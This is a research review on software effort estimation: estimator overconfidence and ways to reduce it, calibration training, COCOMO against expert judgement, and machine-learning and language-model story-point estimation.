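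Underestimating the spread can make the probability of an event either too low or too high. Suppose a manager correctly expects a project to take 1,000 hours on average, but thinks the standard deviation is 150 hours when it is really 300. If effort follows a bell curve, the manager will put the chance of exceeding 1,300 hours at 2% instead of 16%, and the chance of exceeding 900 hours at 75% instead of 63%. If the company raised every rating to correct for the manager's overconfidence, it would improve the first estimate but make the second worse.

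Risk registers mostly list problems that managers consider possible but not likely. For entries about effort, such as "the project needs 30% more hours than planned", the evidence from ranges therefore suggests that ratings will tend to be too low, unless the effort estimate is too high. This exception matters. For example, one of the seven consultancy teams gave a range of 1,500 to 2,000 hours for the project that took 766. That team would presumably have said that the project was almost certain to exceed 1,000 hours.

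The evidence is much less informative about events that are not part of a spread of outcomes, such as a supplier going bankrupt. The chance of bankruptcy depends mainly on how often such suppliers fail, and a manager can overestimate or underestimate it. Overconfidence does seem to carry over from one kind of range to another. Ben-David and colleagues found that executives who gave narrow ranges for the stock market also gave narrow ranges for the returns on their own companies' projects. In the toy project study, however, the link between ranges and risk ratings was only faint.

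## Why does overconfidence persist, and what reduces it?

Researchers have documented overconfidence in software work more often than they have tested ways to reduce it. Mohanani, Salman and colleagues (2017), in *Cognitive Biases in Software Engineering*, reviewed 65 papers on biases in the field and found few that examined remedies. They list possible remedies from the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff: warning people that they may be biased, telling them which way the bias usually runs, giving them feedback on their own record, and training them at length. According to the review, the first three rarely work and long training can be very expensive.

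Fischhoff's alternative is to change the task instead of the person. In Planning Poker, for example, team members reveal their estimates at the same time so that nobody anchors on the first figure. This doesn't correct optimism that the whole team shares, which needs a different remedy.

### Ranges that ignore the requested confidence

Overconfidence persists partly because estimators pay little attention to the confidence level they are given. When Jørgensen and colleagues interviewed people from their first two studies, some described their minimum and maximum as absolute limits and others as "almost certain". The interviewees did not seem to think seriously about the difference between 70%, 90% and 99% confidence.

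The researchers tested this in Study C with 105 students on an introductory programming course. Every student estimated the same programming task and gave a range, but four groups received different instructions about how confident to be.

| Requested confidence | Students | Median relative width | Width needed if 0.8 is right for 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 28 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 75% | 26 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
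| 90% | 24 | 0.7 | 2.0 |
| 99% | 27 | 0.7 | 3.1 |

If effort follows a bell curve, as the last column assumes, a range with a relative width of 0.7 would contain the actual effort about 45% of the time, even if the student who gave it was supposed to be 99% confident.

The students never wrote the program, so the study has no hit rates. Jørgensen and colleagues also warn that a student asked for both a 50% range and a 99% range would probably make the 99% range wider. But estimators normally give only one range, so they have nothing to compare it with. A follow-up experiment, *The Ignorance of Confidence Levels in Minimum-Maximum Software Development Effort Intervals*, found the same problem among software developers. The group told to be 80% confident gave almost the same ranges as the group told to be 98% confident. Under a bell curve, the 98% ranges should have been 1.8 times as wide.

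A manager therefore can't get a safer range just by asking for more confidence. Jørgensen and colleagues doubt that anyone can work out a 90% range from knowing how to do a task, because setting one requires knowing how much effort similar tasks have taken. Technical knowledge may even make estimates worse, since the only individual ranges in Study B that contained the actual effort came from engagement managers, not developers. The researchers suggest that developers add up the steps they can foresee and miss the rest, while less technical people compare the whole project with earlier ones.

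### Asking for a probability instead of a range

If people ignore the confidence percentage when they set an effort range, one solution is to give them the range and ask how likely the actual effort is to fall within it. *Uncertainty Intervals Versus Interval Uncertainty* (Jørgensen and Teigen, 2002) reports an experiment that compared the two methods.

The researchers paid 29 experienced developers and project managers to take part and divided them at random into two groups. One group gave 90% ranges. The other stated the probability that the actual effort would be between half and twice their estimate. Everyone practised on ten real projects and then estimated 30 tasks from a telecommunications company. They had data on five earlier tasks to guide them, and they learned the actual effort after each estimate. Jørgensen later published these results:

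| Tasks | Hit rate of 90% ranges | Average stated probability for fixed limits | Hit rate of fixed limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice projects | 58% | 83% | 83% |
| 1–10 | 64% | 73% | 67% |
| 11–20 | 70% | 71% | 69% |
| 21–30 | 81% | 71% | 73% |

The group with fixed limits was never more than 6 percentage points out. The other group was 32 points too confident during practice and still 9 points too confident on the last ten tasks. (The 14 professionals whose 90% ranges Jørgensen analysed in 2019 probably took part in this experiment, so their results are not separate evidence.)

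Jørgensen then tried both ways of asking at two Norwegian companies, which assigned them at random to real projects. The 90% ranges for 47 projects, described earlier, had a hit rate of 74%. For 23 other projects, estimators rated how likely the work was to take more than half the estimate and how likely it was to take less than twice the estimate. Their answers averaged 88%, and the reported hit rate was 87%.

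This match is uncertain because the paper doesn't make clear whether 87% refers to the 46 answers or the 23 projects. The estimators' average confidence of 88% in each limit implies a 76% chance that the effort falls between the two. If the 87% refers to answers, 40 of the 46 were hits and 17 of the 23 projects (74%) fell between the limits, close to the implied 76%. If it refers to projects, 20 of the 23 fell between the limits and the estimators were too cautious. Neither reading suggests overconfidence, although 23 projects are too few to measure calibration precisely.

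The projects with the reversed question had an average estimation error of 36%, compared with 22% for the others. They were therefore not easier to estimate, and their larger errors should have made overconfidence more likely.

Jørgensen offers two explanations for the improvement. The first is that the reversed question fits the way people remember past projects. A manager who recalls that about one project in ten overran by more than 50% can use that figure directly. To give a 90% maximum, the same manager would have to rank past overruns and find the one that only a tenth of projects exceeded. The second is that people may find it less embarrassing to doubt somebody else's limits than to propose very wide ones themselves.

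Reversing the question improved calibration but not discrimination, meaning it did not help estimators tell uncertain projects from predictable ones. Their stated probabilities were as weakly correlated with errors (−0.26) as the widths of the 90% ranges had been.

Jørgensen cautions that it may also work only for wide limits. The ten professionals studied by Gruschke and Jørgensen gave themselves a 58% chance, on average, of finishing within 10% of their estimate, but did so for only 18% of tasks. Even for limits of half and twice the estimate, they gave a 93% chance, but only 68% of tasks fell within those limits. They were estimating their own work on an unfamiliar program, without the practice projects or the data on earlier tasks that the 2002 experiment provided. Those aids may explain part of the difference, but estimators at the two companies in the field study did well without a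 formal process for assessing uncertainty.

The answer to a reversed question is in effect a risk rating, such as the probability that a task will need more than twice the estimated effort. Results for these ratings range from good calibration to severe overconfidence.

### Narrow ranges look competent

Some estimators know their ranges are too narrow but have reasons to keep them that way. One developer told Jørgensen and colleagues that very wide ranges would "be interpreted as a total lack of competence". Study D tested whether this fear was justified.

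The participants were 37 software professionals from a Norwegian company, all with some experience managing projects or parts of them. After a short lesson on effort ranges, they compared two imaginary developers who had estimated the same five tasks. Both developers gave the same most likely effort for each task and claimed 90% confidence in their ranges. One developer's ranges contained the actual effort for three of the five tasks. The other's ranges were more than twice as wide and contained it for four.

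| Question | Developer with narrow ranges | Developer with wide ranges | No difference or don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose estimates would you prefer? | 35 | 2 | 0 |
| Who knew more about how to do the tasks? | 29 | 1 | 7 |
| Who knew more about the uncertainty? | 11 | 17 | 9 |

This preference is partly reasonable. The hit rates differed by only one task, and a range of 5 to 30 hours is hard to plan around when a task is expected to take 10. But of the 17 people who thought the developer with wide ranges understood the uncertainty better, at least 15 still preferred the other developer's estimates. They seem to have treated knowing how to do a task and knowing how uncertain it is as separate skills, and to have valued the first more.

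In a second comparison, the two developers gave identical ranges, which contained the actual effort for three of the five tasks. One developer claimed 90% confidence and the other 60%, so the less confident one was perfectly calibrated on these tasks. Fifteen participants preferred the overconfident developer, 14 preferred the calibrated one and eight had no preference or didn't know. Of the 15 who preferred the overconfident developer, 11 said the calibrated one knew more about the uncertainty.

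A developer who admitted to 60% confidence therefore lost much less support than one who gave wide ranges. This further supports using the reversed question, which lets people express doubt through a lower probability. The reversed question doesn't remove the incentive to sound sure, since the overconfident developer still got as much support as the calibrated one. The participants could also see the actual results, so managers who never compare ranges with outcomes have even less reason to prefer a cautious estimator.

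### When a longer list of risks makes people more optimistic

Asking a team to think harder about what could go wrong may increase overconfidence, although it seems an obvious way to reduce it. Psychologists found that students who had to list twelve ways of failing an exam expected to do better than students who had to list three. Jørgensen looked for the same effect among software professionals in *Identification of More Risks Can Lead to Increased Over-Optimism* (2010).

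In four experiments, Jørgensen randomly assigned participants to spend less or more effort identifying risks. Developers then estimated the work for a small system and the chance of success, defined mainly as the estimate being roughly right. In the fourth experiment, project managers judged whether next year's project management conference would attract at least 200 people and satisfy them.

| Participants | Average number of risks listed | Median effort estimate (hours) | Median probability of success |
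|---|---|---|---|
| 52 developers, Ukraine | 2.5 or 3.0 | 160 or 150 | 80% or 80% |
| 49 developers, Vietnam | 1.0 or 3.4 | 120 or 80 | 80% or 85% |
| 50 developers, Poland | 1.0 or 4.1 | 316 or 200 | 70% or 80% |
| 29 project managers, Norway | 2.9 or 7.9 | – | 55% or 70% |

The first figure in each cell is for the group that did less risk identification. The groups that did more gave lower effort estimates in all three experiments that collected them. They were also at least as confident of success, even though a lower estimate is easier to overrun. Developers in these groups were 8 to 19 percentage points more likely to rate their competence for the job as good or very good.

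None of the four experiments is convincing alone. Their one-sided p-values ranged from 0.05 to 0.3, so even with no real effect, differences at least this large would arise 5% to 30% of the time. Combining the experiments with Stouffer's method gives a p-value of about 0.06 for the effort estimates and 0.02 for confidence in success. This is moderate evidence of a real effect, probably stronger for confidence than for effort.

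Only the Polish experiment can show that the lower estimates were also less accurate, because four companies had already built nearly the same system. Their median effort was about 700 hours. Both groups of developers were far too optimistic, but those who had listed more risks underestimated by more.

Jørgensen's main explanation is that people judge the overall danger by how they feel when they finish listing risks. They usually begin with the most serious risk and end with a minor one, which is then freshest in their minds when they estimate the work. Of the 25 Polish developers who made longer lists, 15 rated their first risk as high in severity, but only 3 rated their last risk that way. People may also assume that few risks remain when they struggle to think of another, or feel that naming a risk gives them some control over it. The experiments can't distinguish between these explanations.

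The Polish developers also rated each risk's probability and severity as low, medium or high, much as they would in a simple risk register. Doing so did not prevent the effect. A team can therefore record several risks and still make an estimate that doesn't allow enough for them.

These results are compatible with Jørgensen's view that thorough risk identification is essential. He chose simple systems so that longer risk lists would be unlikely to reveal anything important. The developers in the Ukrainian experiment typically spent 10 to 20 minutes on the whole exercise. All the participants made their judgements immediately after listing the risks, without planning any responses. On a complex project, a longer search may uncover a serious problem that rightly raises the estimate. A full process run by experienced managers may also weaken or remove the effect.

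Jørgensen's proposed remedy is to estimate the work before discussing the risks, assuming that nothing substantial goes wrong. The team then adds the expected effect of each risk, plus an allowance for problems that nobody has thought of, so identifying another risk can only raise the estimate. If the work would take 200 hours without problems, a 30% chance of a 100-hour problem adds 30 hours, a 10% chance of a 150-hour problem adds 15, and an allowance of 40 hours for unknown problems brings the total to 285 hours.

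Jørgensen had seen experienced project managers work this way but had not yet tested the method. The method also depends on well-calibrated probabilities. If the first problem actually has a 60% chance of occurring, the team should have added 60 hours for it instead of 30.

### Feedback after every task

Software professionals rarely find out how good their ranges were. Any feedback usually comes late, when they may have forgotten their assumptions and can blame a miss on changes to the project. Gruschke and Jørgensen tested whether prompt feedback would help.

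Five student developers each completed 14 to 18 small, unrelated Java programs over five working days. Ten hired consultants each made the same five changes to an existing web system, which took them between 11.5 and 45.5 hours in total. Before starting each task, the developers estimated the effort and stated the probability that the actual effort would fall within each of three ranges. The researchers tested the finished program immediately, and the developer could compare the estimate with the actual effort before starting the next task.

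| Group and limits (as a share of the estimate) | Early tasks: stated probability | Early tasks: hit rate | Late tasks: stated probability | Late tasks: hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students, 90–110% | 50% | 16% | 43% | 8% |
| Students, 60–150% | 82% | 68% | 80% | 64% |
| Students, 50–200% | 96% | 92% | 96% | 88% |
| Professionals, 90–110% | 56% | 7% | 62% | 35% |
| Professionals, 60–150% | 80% | 50% | 81% | 70% |
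| Professionals, 50–200% | 94% | 60% | 91% | 80% |

For students, the early tasks are the first five and the late tasks are the last five. For professionals, they are the first three and the last two. As a group, the students were no better calibrated at the end. The professionals' overconfidence fell because their estimates became more accurate, with the average error dropping from 74% to 28%. Their stated probabilities hardly changed, so they had not become more cautious. Their estimates probably improved because they got to know the system, and they might well be as overconfident as before on another unfamiliar system.

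Gruschke and Jørgensen judged that three of the five students had improved, but perhaps only one of the ten professionals. That professional's stated probability for the middle set of limits fell from 75% on the first task to 50% on the last, against a hit rate of 40%. The developer said in an interview that they had become "more humble". Two other professionals were reasonably well calibrated for the two narrower sets of limits from the start, but they were also the fastest programmers and may simply have met fewer surprises.

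How developers used the feedback seems to have mattered. Some compared their stated probabilities with their past hit rate or with their errors on similar tasks, while others relied on what felt right. Five of the six developers who improved or gave the most realistic answers had mainly made such comparisons, but only two of the other nine had. A researcher classified the methods without knowing how well each developer had done, which reduces the risk of bias. Still, the sample is small and most developers used some intuition, so the link is only suggestive.

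Developers also discounted evidence that their estimates were wrong. Some counted a task as a hit if it ended only five minutes outside the limits, and they often dismissed very large overruns as exceptions they could not learn from. The professionals may have accepted that their early answers were overconfident but believed they had since learned enough to justify the same confidence.

Five tasks are also too few to reveal much about a person's calibration, so even a conscientious developer could easily draw the wrong conclusion. In the experiment by Jørgensen and Teigen, people who gave 90% ranges raised their hit rate from 58% to 81% with feedback on 40 projects and tasks. Calibration can therefore improve when people get enough feedback, but few developers complete 40 comparable projects in a career.

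Perhaps people need time to reflect on the feedback. In a later experiment, researchers randomly assigned 20 professionals to two groups of ten and gave them the same five programming tasks the consultants had done. One group spent at least 30 minutes after each task on a "lessons learned" session. (The group without these sessions may have been the same ten consultants.) In each session, participants saw their estimate, the actual effort and whether that effort had fallen within each set of limits, then wrote down the reasons for any errors and how the experience should change their next estimate.

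The sessions did not produce more accurate estimates or more realistic probabilities. A follow-up study with 83 professionals may help explain why. People who received feedback on other professionals' estimates became more realistic than people who received the same feedback presented as being about their own estimates. People may find it easier to accept that others misjudge their work than to apply the lesson to themselves. A company that wants its managers to learn from past projects might therefore do better to show them their colleagues' records as well as their own.

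### Calibration training

Training gives people practice much faster than projects do, because an instructor can ask dozens of questions with known answers in an afternoon. Goldenson and Stoddard (2013), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Expert Judgment*, tested such training at the Software Engineering Institute, a research centre at Carnegie Mellon University. Their 36 participants, most of them graduate students with some industrial experience, were in three groups, two at the university and one in Melbourne.

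Participants answered factual questions by giving ranges that they were 90% confident contained the correct answers. After each round they saw the correct answers and discussed how to do better, for example by thinking of reasons they might be wrong before settling on a range. Fourteen people answered four rounds of 20 general knowledge questions, such as the height of the Hoover Dam. Twenty-nine people, including seven of those 14, answered three rounds of ten questions about existing open-source software, such as how many person-years of work a web browser had taken.

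| Median result | General knowledge, first round | General knowledge, fourth round | Software, first round | Software, third round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate of 90% ranges | 40% | 80% | 10% | 70% |
| Width of range, relative to correct answer | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| Error of the range's midpoint, relative to correct answer | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.88 | 0.19 |

The hit rate for general knowledge dipped slightly in the third round before reaching 80%. In both parts of the study, people gave wider ranges at the end than at the start, as the trainers had hoped. But most of the improvement on the software questions came from guesses that were much closer to the correct answers. If errors followed a bell curve, raising the hit rate from 10% to 70% through width alone would have required ranges about eight times as wide, and the median width grew by only about half.

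One likely reason is that the participants had better information. From the second software round on, Goldenson and Stoddard described each system in more detail and supplied a table of facts about similar systems. Of the 29 people who rated this material, 11 said they could not have managed without it. The median relative width of the participants' ranges rose to 0.70 in the second round, then fell to 0.48 in the third, which suggests people gradually learned to use the data to narrow their ranges.

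The questions also changed. The first software round asked only about the amount of code and effort, while later rounds also asked for facts such as the year a project began. Someone who answers 2000 when the correct year is 2005 is off by only 0.25% on this measure, so easier questions may explain some of the improvement in accuracy. The study had no comparison group that answered the same questions without training, so the effects of practice, data and question type cannot be separated.

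The seven people who had taken the general knowledge training the day before gave wider ranges on the software questions and had more hits than seven others from the same group. The difference in hits was statistically significant only in the second round. One of the trained people wrote that they "went back to my bad habits for the first test", which suggests that the lesson can fade overnight when the subject changes.

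At the end of the training, the median hit rates were still 10 to 20 percentage points below the 90% that people claimed. The test questions were also easier than real forecasts because the answers already existed, participants saw them within minutes, and nobody had a budget to win or a reputation for competence to protect. The results show that people can widen their ranges and use reference data during a session of about three hours, but not that a manager will do the same months later when estimating a new project.

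The institute also needed experts to judge probabilities as well as ranges. It was developing a method for estimating the cost of large defence programmes, in which experts have to judge how likely particular things are to change, such as the programme's requirements. Goldenson and Stoddard therefore planned to add true-or-false questions. Participants would state how confident they were in each answer, and the researchers would calculate a Brier score.

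## Are formal models more accurate than experts at estimating effort?

Training and feedback are meant to improve the expert's judgement, whereas a formal model leaves the last step of the estimate to a formula. *Negative Results for Software Effort Estimation* (Menzies, Yang and colleagues, 2016), which Boehm co-wrote, recounts how a division manager's complaint at TRW led him to begin developing one such model, COCOMO (Constructive Cost Model), in 1976. The manager complained of having to sign software proposals for more than $50 million each. The company's best experts had agreed on the figures, but nobody could explain why the cost should be $50 million and not $30 million or $100 million.

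### From lines of code to person-months

The version of COCOMO released in 2000, COCOMO II, uses this formula:

Effort = 2.94 × M × Size^(0.91 + 0.01 × S)

Effort is in person-months of 152 hours, and size is in thousands of lines of code. M is the product of 17 "effort multipliers", such as the programmers' ability and the program's complexity. S is the sum of five "scale factors", such as how familiar this kind of software is and how well the team works together. Because the scale factors are in the exponent, they matter more on larger projects.

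The estimator rates each factor on a scale from very low to extremely high, and a published table turns the ratings into numbers. Suppose a program will have 10,000 lines and all five scale factors get the middle rating. Their values add up to 18.97, which makes the exponent about 1.10. If the multipliers also all get the middle rating, M is 1 and the estimate is 2.94 × 10^1.10, or 37 person-months. If the programmers are less able than usual (a multiplier of 1.15) and the program is more complex (1.17), the estimate rises to 50 person-months, or about 7,600 hours.

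| Input | Value in the example | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Constants | 2.94 and 0.91 | Fitted to past projects |
| Size | 10 | Judged before the work starts |
| Five scale factors | 18.97 in total | Ratings judged, numbers fitted |
| Programmers' ability | 1.15 | Rating judged, number fitted |
| Complexity | 1.17 | Rating judged, number fitted |
| Fifteen other multipliers | 1.00 each | Mostly judged |

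If the program turns out to need 13,000 lines, the same formula gives 66 person-months, so a 30% error in size becomes a 33% error in effort. The ratings matter even more, because they can make the highest estimate for a program of a given size more than a thousand times the lowest. The formula always gives the same answer for the same 23 inputs, but two people may choose different inputs.

### Why rules usually beat experts

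Outside software, formal models have a strong record against experts. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed 20 studies and found that statistical rules usually predicted better than clinicians. By 1986 he cited nearly 90 studies, on subjects from football results to liver disease, and barely half a dozen favoured the clinician even weakly. A 2000 meta-analysis by Grove and colleagues found that mechanical predictions of human behaviour were as good as or better than clinicians' predictions in a wide range of circumstances.

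Jørgensen cites two explanations from Dawes, Faust and Meehl for why rules can be more accurate than experts. Rules are consistent, while an expert may judge the same case differently on another day. Rules also weight each piece of information as past results justify. Experts find this difficult, partly because they get poor feedback on their judgements, and irrelevant details can sway them.

Jørgensen doubts that this applies to software. A medical formula can rely on human biology, which stays much the same. Programming tools, methods and products change often, so a formula that fitted last year's projects may be wrong for this year's.

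Experts also know things that a formula leaves out. A manager may know that one of the developers has already built something very similar. Psychologists call such facts "broken leg" cues, after the example of a formula that correctly predicts someone's weekly trip to the cinema until the person breaks a leg. Adding every such fact to an effort model is impractical because most never matter, and a model with many variables and few past projects will overfit, matching chance patterns in the old data that won't recur.

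Research on business forecasting found that judgement was more accurate than models when forecasters had a lot of relevant context or when conditions were changing, and that models were more accurate in stable periods. But irrelevant information made experts less accurate than models. We therefore can't predict from this general evidence which method will be more accurate in software.

### Ten studies to six

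In a 2007 review, Jørgensen looked for every study that compared expert judgement with formal models for estimating software effort. The review covered sixteen studies, and for thirteen of them the original researchers checked how he had classified their work. Experts were more accurate on average in ten studies and models in six. If each study were a coin toss, one method or the other would win at least ten of the sixteen about 45% of the time, so the count alone is weak evidence that experts are more accurate.

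Jørgensen's 2004 paper *A Review of Studies on Expert Estimation of Software Development Effort* had found an even closer split among fifteen studies, with five favouring experts, five favouring models and five finding no difference. The 2007 review had no category for ties. For example, it counted a survey of 597 Dutch companies as favouring experts, while the 2004 review had counted it as showing no difference. The 2004 review also included the one-variable model of maintenance problems, which doesn't estimate effort.

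Of the six field studies in the 2007 review, three found formal models more accurate and three found experts more accurate, but none found a large difference. These studies are probably the best guide to ordinary practice, since they include most of the observations and the experts had their usual information.

Jørgensen also averaged the errors from the twelve studies that reported them as percentages, weighting by the number of estimates. The average error was 99% for experts and 107% for models. Both are far higher than the 30% to 40% typical of real projects, because a few laboratory studies contributed many very poor estimates. Leaving out the worst of them reduced the average error to 78% for both methods.

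Percentage error can't exceed 100% when an estimate is too low, but it has no limit when an estimate is too high. Someone who estimated zero hours for every project would have an average error of exactly 100%, about the same as the experts and the models. The difference between 99% and 107% is therefore very weak evidence about which method is more useful.

The study that Jørgensen left out shows how a few people can determine the result. Five experienced professionals and two models estimated ten completed projects. The best expert, who also knew the most about similar projects, was off by 32% on average, and the worst, whose background was in military software, by 1,107%. A model based on function points, which measure size by what the software does, was off by 107%, and COCOMO by 758%. The experts' average error was 298% and the models' was 433%, so the study counts as favouring experts,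 although the function-point model was more accurate than three of the five.

The participants in that study worked from a list of 37 project attributes instead of written requirements, which suited the models better than the people. However, nobody had fitted the models to the organisations whose projects they were estimating.

How well a model is fitted to the organisation seems to matter. The table counts studies by result. Some studies tested several models and appear in more than one row, and others reported too little to be included.

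| How far the model was fitted to the organisation | Experts more accurate | Model more accurate | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little or not at all | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Partly, using its own productivity figures | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Fully, using only its own or similar projects | 2 | 4 | 3 |

This may explain why models have done better over time. Experts were more accurate than models in six of the eight earliest studies but only four of the eight latest. The later studies more often tested models built for the organisation. With so few studies, both patterns could be due to chance.

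The evidence on whether context helps experts is less clear. Experts' average error was 157% in studies where they had the same information as the models, and 36% in studies where they had more. This suggests that context helps a great deal, but the studies differed in other ways, and the 157% average includes the laboratory study with the 1,107% error. Experts also beat models in three of the four studies where both had the same information, but in only seven of the twelve where experts had more. Extra knowledge therefore can't be the only reason experts compared well with models.

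Models may be most useful for preventing very large overruns. In the Dutch survey, companies that used function points had fewer overruns above 100%, though their estimates were no more accurate overall. At a large telecommunications company, five projects that used a function-point model had more accurate estimates than 21 that relied on experts, mainly because they avoided very large overruns. Most of those five also had an expert estimate, so the advantage may have come from using both methods.

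### Easier tasks and self-fulfilling estimates

Field comparisons can favour models because companies don't use them on every project. Jørgensen and Stein Grimstad analysed one set of projects in which model-based estimates looked significantly more accurate than expert estimates. But estimators rarely used the model early in a project, when little was known, and never used it when they had no experience of similar work. When the researchers compared tasks of similar difficulty, the two methods were equally accurate. None of the other field studies made this adjustment.

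Another bias favours experts, because developers can cut features or fill spare time to match their own estimates. In a study of 140 changes to one system, for example, only the experts' estimates could influence the work, because the researchers produced the models' estimates separately.

Models and experts may also have been estimating different quantities. A model usually predicts the most likely effort, while an expert may give the planned or budgeted effort, which is often lower. Managers may set low estimates if they think a generous budget encourages slow work. Such estimates would count as inaccurate even if the managers expected an overrun.

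Most of the studies don't describe how the experts worked. They group quick guesses with estimates made using checklists and records of past projects. Only one allowed a comparison between models and groups of experts, although companies often estimate large projects in groups.

### Using both

Four of the sixteen studies tested combinations of experts and models. The combination beat both methods in two studies and matched the best model in another, while in the fourth the experts alone were slightly more accurate. Jørgensen concluded that combinations are about as accurate as the best single method, which is useful because it is hard to tell in advance which method will be best. An expert's past accuracy is some guide to later accuracy. Among twenty professionals, accuracy on earlier and later tasks correlated at 0.40.

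Averaging an expert's estimate with a model's works because their errors partly cancel. If the expert and the model are unbiased and have errors of the same typical size, the typical error of their average is √((1 + r) / 2) times as large, where r is the correlation between their errors. Averaging therefore cuts the typical error by 29% if the errors are uncorrelated, by 11% if the correlation is 0.6, and by 5% if it is 0.8.

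Ihsine and Ihsine (2026), in *Governed Human–AI Prioritization Under Uncertainty*, simulated combining estimates from an expert, a comparison with past work, a formula and an AI system, with more weight given to those with smaller past errors. When the errors were independent, the combination's average error was 42% smaller than the best single estimator's. When the errors were correlated at 0.6, the advantage was only 4%, and at 0.8 the combination was worse than the best estimator alone. Because the data are simulated, they can't show how strongly errors are correlated in real companies.

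The errors in a manager's estimate and a model's estimate can become correlated. If a manager underestimates a program's size, uses that size to judge the effort and then enters it into COCOMO, both estimates will be too low. Their agreement may reassure the manager, but it isn't independent confirmation. Having someone else choose the model's inputs should reduce this correlation.

### Jørgensen against Boehm

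In *Software Development Effort Estimation* (2009), Jørgensen and Boehm debated whether formal models or expert judgement deserved more attention. Both favour combining the two, but they agreed to take opposite sides.

Jørgensen argued that companies and researchers should concentrate on improving expert judgement. Formal models had existed for more than 40 years and been the subject of over a thousand studies and reports, yet they had not proved more accurate than experts. Only 15% of journal papers on effort estimation analysed expert judgement. If simple, unstructured judgement could match models that had been studied far more, then checklists and better group methods might make it more accurate than the models.

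Boehm didn't find the experts' ten wins in sixteen studies conclusive, partly because many of the studies used completed projects, about which far more is known than at the start of a new one. He also pointed to the poor record of everyday estimates, citing an analysis of 50 projects in which only four estimates were within 10% of the actual figure. If most companies rely on experts, this suggests that expert judgement is often inaccurate. Jørgensen agreed that experts do badly, but said this made it more surprising that models did no better. Boehm's figures don't show how well models would have estimated the same projects, so they don't establish which method is more accurate.

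Jørgensen and Boehm disagreed about whether software size reliably predicts effort. Jørgensen cited an analysis of 12 project data sets in which the relation between the two varied greatly. Boehm replied that this was why modern models include so many other factors. A basic version of the original COCOMO, which used size and project type, came within a factor of 1.3 of the actual effort for 29% of 63 projects. Adding 15 factors raised this to 78%. But Boehm had used the same projects to develop the model, so the improvement would probably be smaller on new projects. Jørgensen thought that simple models usually do as well as complex ones, which are more prone to overfitting.

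Jørgensen and Boehm also disagreed about whether models can account for context. Jørgensen gave the example of a serious conflict between a project leader and the best programmer, which would hurt productivity but isn't included mechanically in any model. Boehm answered that COCOMO's ratings of a team's ability already cover how well its members cooperate. That is true, but an expert still has to judge how much the conflict lowers the rating.

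Boehm's best argument was that a customer or senior manager can talk an expert into a lower estimate, while a formula gives a lower figure only if someone changes an input, and that change is on record. Jørgensen replied that the inputs are judgements too, and people can be pressed to change them. Both points are right. In the earlier example, changing the program's complexity from high to normal cuts the estimate from 50 to 43 person-months. A manager can insist on that change, but has to claim that the program is less complex, and a reviewer can challenge the claim. If an expert just lowers the estimate to 43, the reviewer has no such specific claim to check.

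Boehm also surveyed 44 managers and cost specialists about where models were more useful than judgement. They favoured models for preparing cost proposals and judgement for deciding whether to build, buy or outsource software. The respondents were attending events on cost estimation, and their opinions about usefulness are not evidence of accuracy.

Boehm said that the organisations with the best record used both expert judgement and models, and compared their estimates with the results. He no longer expected this to produce perfect estimates, because software changes too quickly. He recommended planning optional features that a team could drop if it ran late. Jørgensen agreed, but said this advice didn't help a company decide whether to spend its limited time on improving judgement or models.

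### COCOMO against newer formulas

Menzies and colleagues asked whether decades of research had produced anything better than COCOMO. They tested several methods on four sets of completed projects, each time fitting the method to all but one project and then estimating that project. For COCOMO II, they used the numbers published in 2000 instead of refitting it. The table gives the median error for three of the data sets, on a scale where 100 means the method does no better than using the effort of a randomly chosen project as the estimate.

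| Method | NASA projects to 1993 (92) | COCOMO data to 2005 (93) | NASA projects to 2010 (17) |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCOMO II | 15 | 13 | 34 |
| Regression tree, a method from the 1990s | 34 | 14 | 46 |
| TEAK (2012), which discards erratic past data | 37 | 33 | 87 |
| ATLM (2015), a form of linear regression | 53 | 94 | 90 |
| Effort of the project closest in lines of code | 23 | 21 | 75 |

No method did significantly better than COCOMO II on any of the data sets. COCOMO II's error on the fourth data set was only 3, but it had an unfair advantage there because it was built using those projects. The researchers concluded that collecting the right data matters more than the choice of method.

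These results partly support both sides of the 2009 debate. More complex methods did not beat an old formula, which is what Jørgensen would have expected. But COCOMO II, with its many ratings, beat estimates based only on lines of code in three of the four data sets, which supports Boehm's case for the extra factors. Refitting COCOMO to each data set never improved its ranking and lowered it on the 2005 data, so local fitting may matter less for a model that already describes projects in detail.

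COCOMO II's low errors don't show that it would estimate effort more accurately than an expert at the start of a project. The comparison included no human estimates, and its records come from completed projects, whose size is usually known. A manager estimating a new project would have to guess its size.

Menzies and colleagues also dispute the idea that hardly anyone uses formal models, saying they are common in aerospace and US government agencies. Surveys in Jørgensen's 2004 review suggest that most other organisations rely on experts. In the Dutch survey, 62% of the organisations that estimated used "intuition and experience" and 16% used formal models.

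### Deep learning and story points

Newer research mostly concerns single tasks in agile projects, where teams build software in short cycles. Agile teams often estimate in story points, which measure a task's effort only relative to the team's other tasks. A task with 8 points should take more work than one with 3, but another team might give the same tasks 5 and 2 points.

In 2019, Choetkiertikul and colleagues introduced Deep-SE, a deep-learning model that predicts a task's story points from its title and description. They reported that, on 16 open-source projects, it beat every simpler method they tried. In *Agile Effort Estimation*, Tawosi, Moussa and Sarro (2022) repeated the test and added 26 projects. Deep-SE was significantly better than giving every task the project's median story points in only 8 of the 42 cases, and training it on more projects didn't help.

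A later model, GPT2SP, seemed to improve on Deep-SE's average error by 6% to 47%. Tawosi and colleagues then found a mistake in the code that calculated the error. After they corrected it, GPT2SP significantly beat the median in only 3 of 16 projects. A separate replication report, also called *Agile Effort Estimation* (2022), shows that GPT2SP's results depended on the project. Its average error was 1.57 points against 2.31 for the median in the Jira Software project, and 0.86 against 0.92 in Talend ESB.

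These tests can't show whether models are better than people, because they score the models against the story points that developers assigned. If a team underestimates a certain kind of task, a model that predicts its story points perfectly will repeat the mistake. An earlier study by Abrahamsson and colleagues (2011) did compare models with developers. The developers did better on one industrial project, and on the other the best model's accuracy was within the developers' range.

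### Language models as estimators

Large language models can estimate a task without training on the project's data. In *Agile Story Point Estimation with Large Language Models*, Shetty, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2026) tested four of them on the same 16 projects that Choetkiertikul and colleagues had used. The best, Kimi K2, ranked tasks with an average correlation of 0.41 to the developers' ranking, compared with 0.34 for the best deep-learning model, which was trained on 80% of each project's data. Showing Kimi five examples from the project raised its correlation to 0.45.

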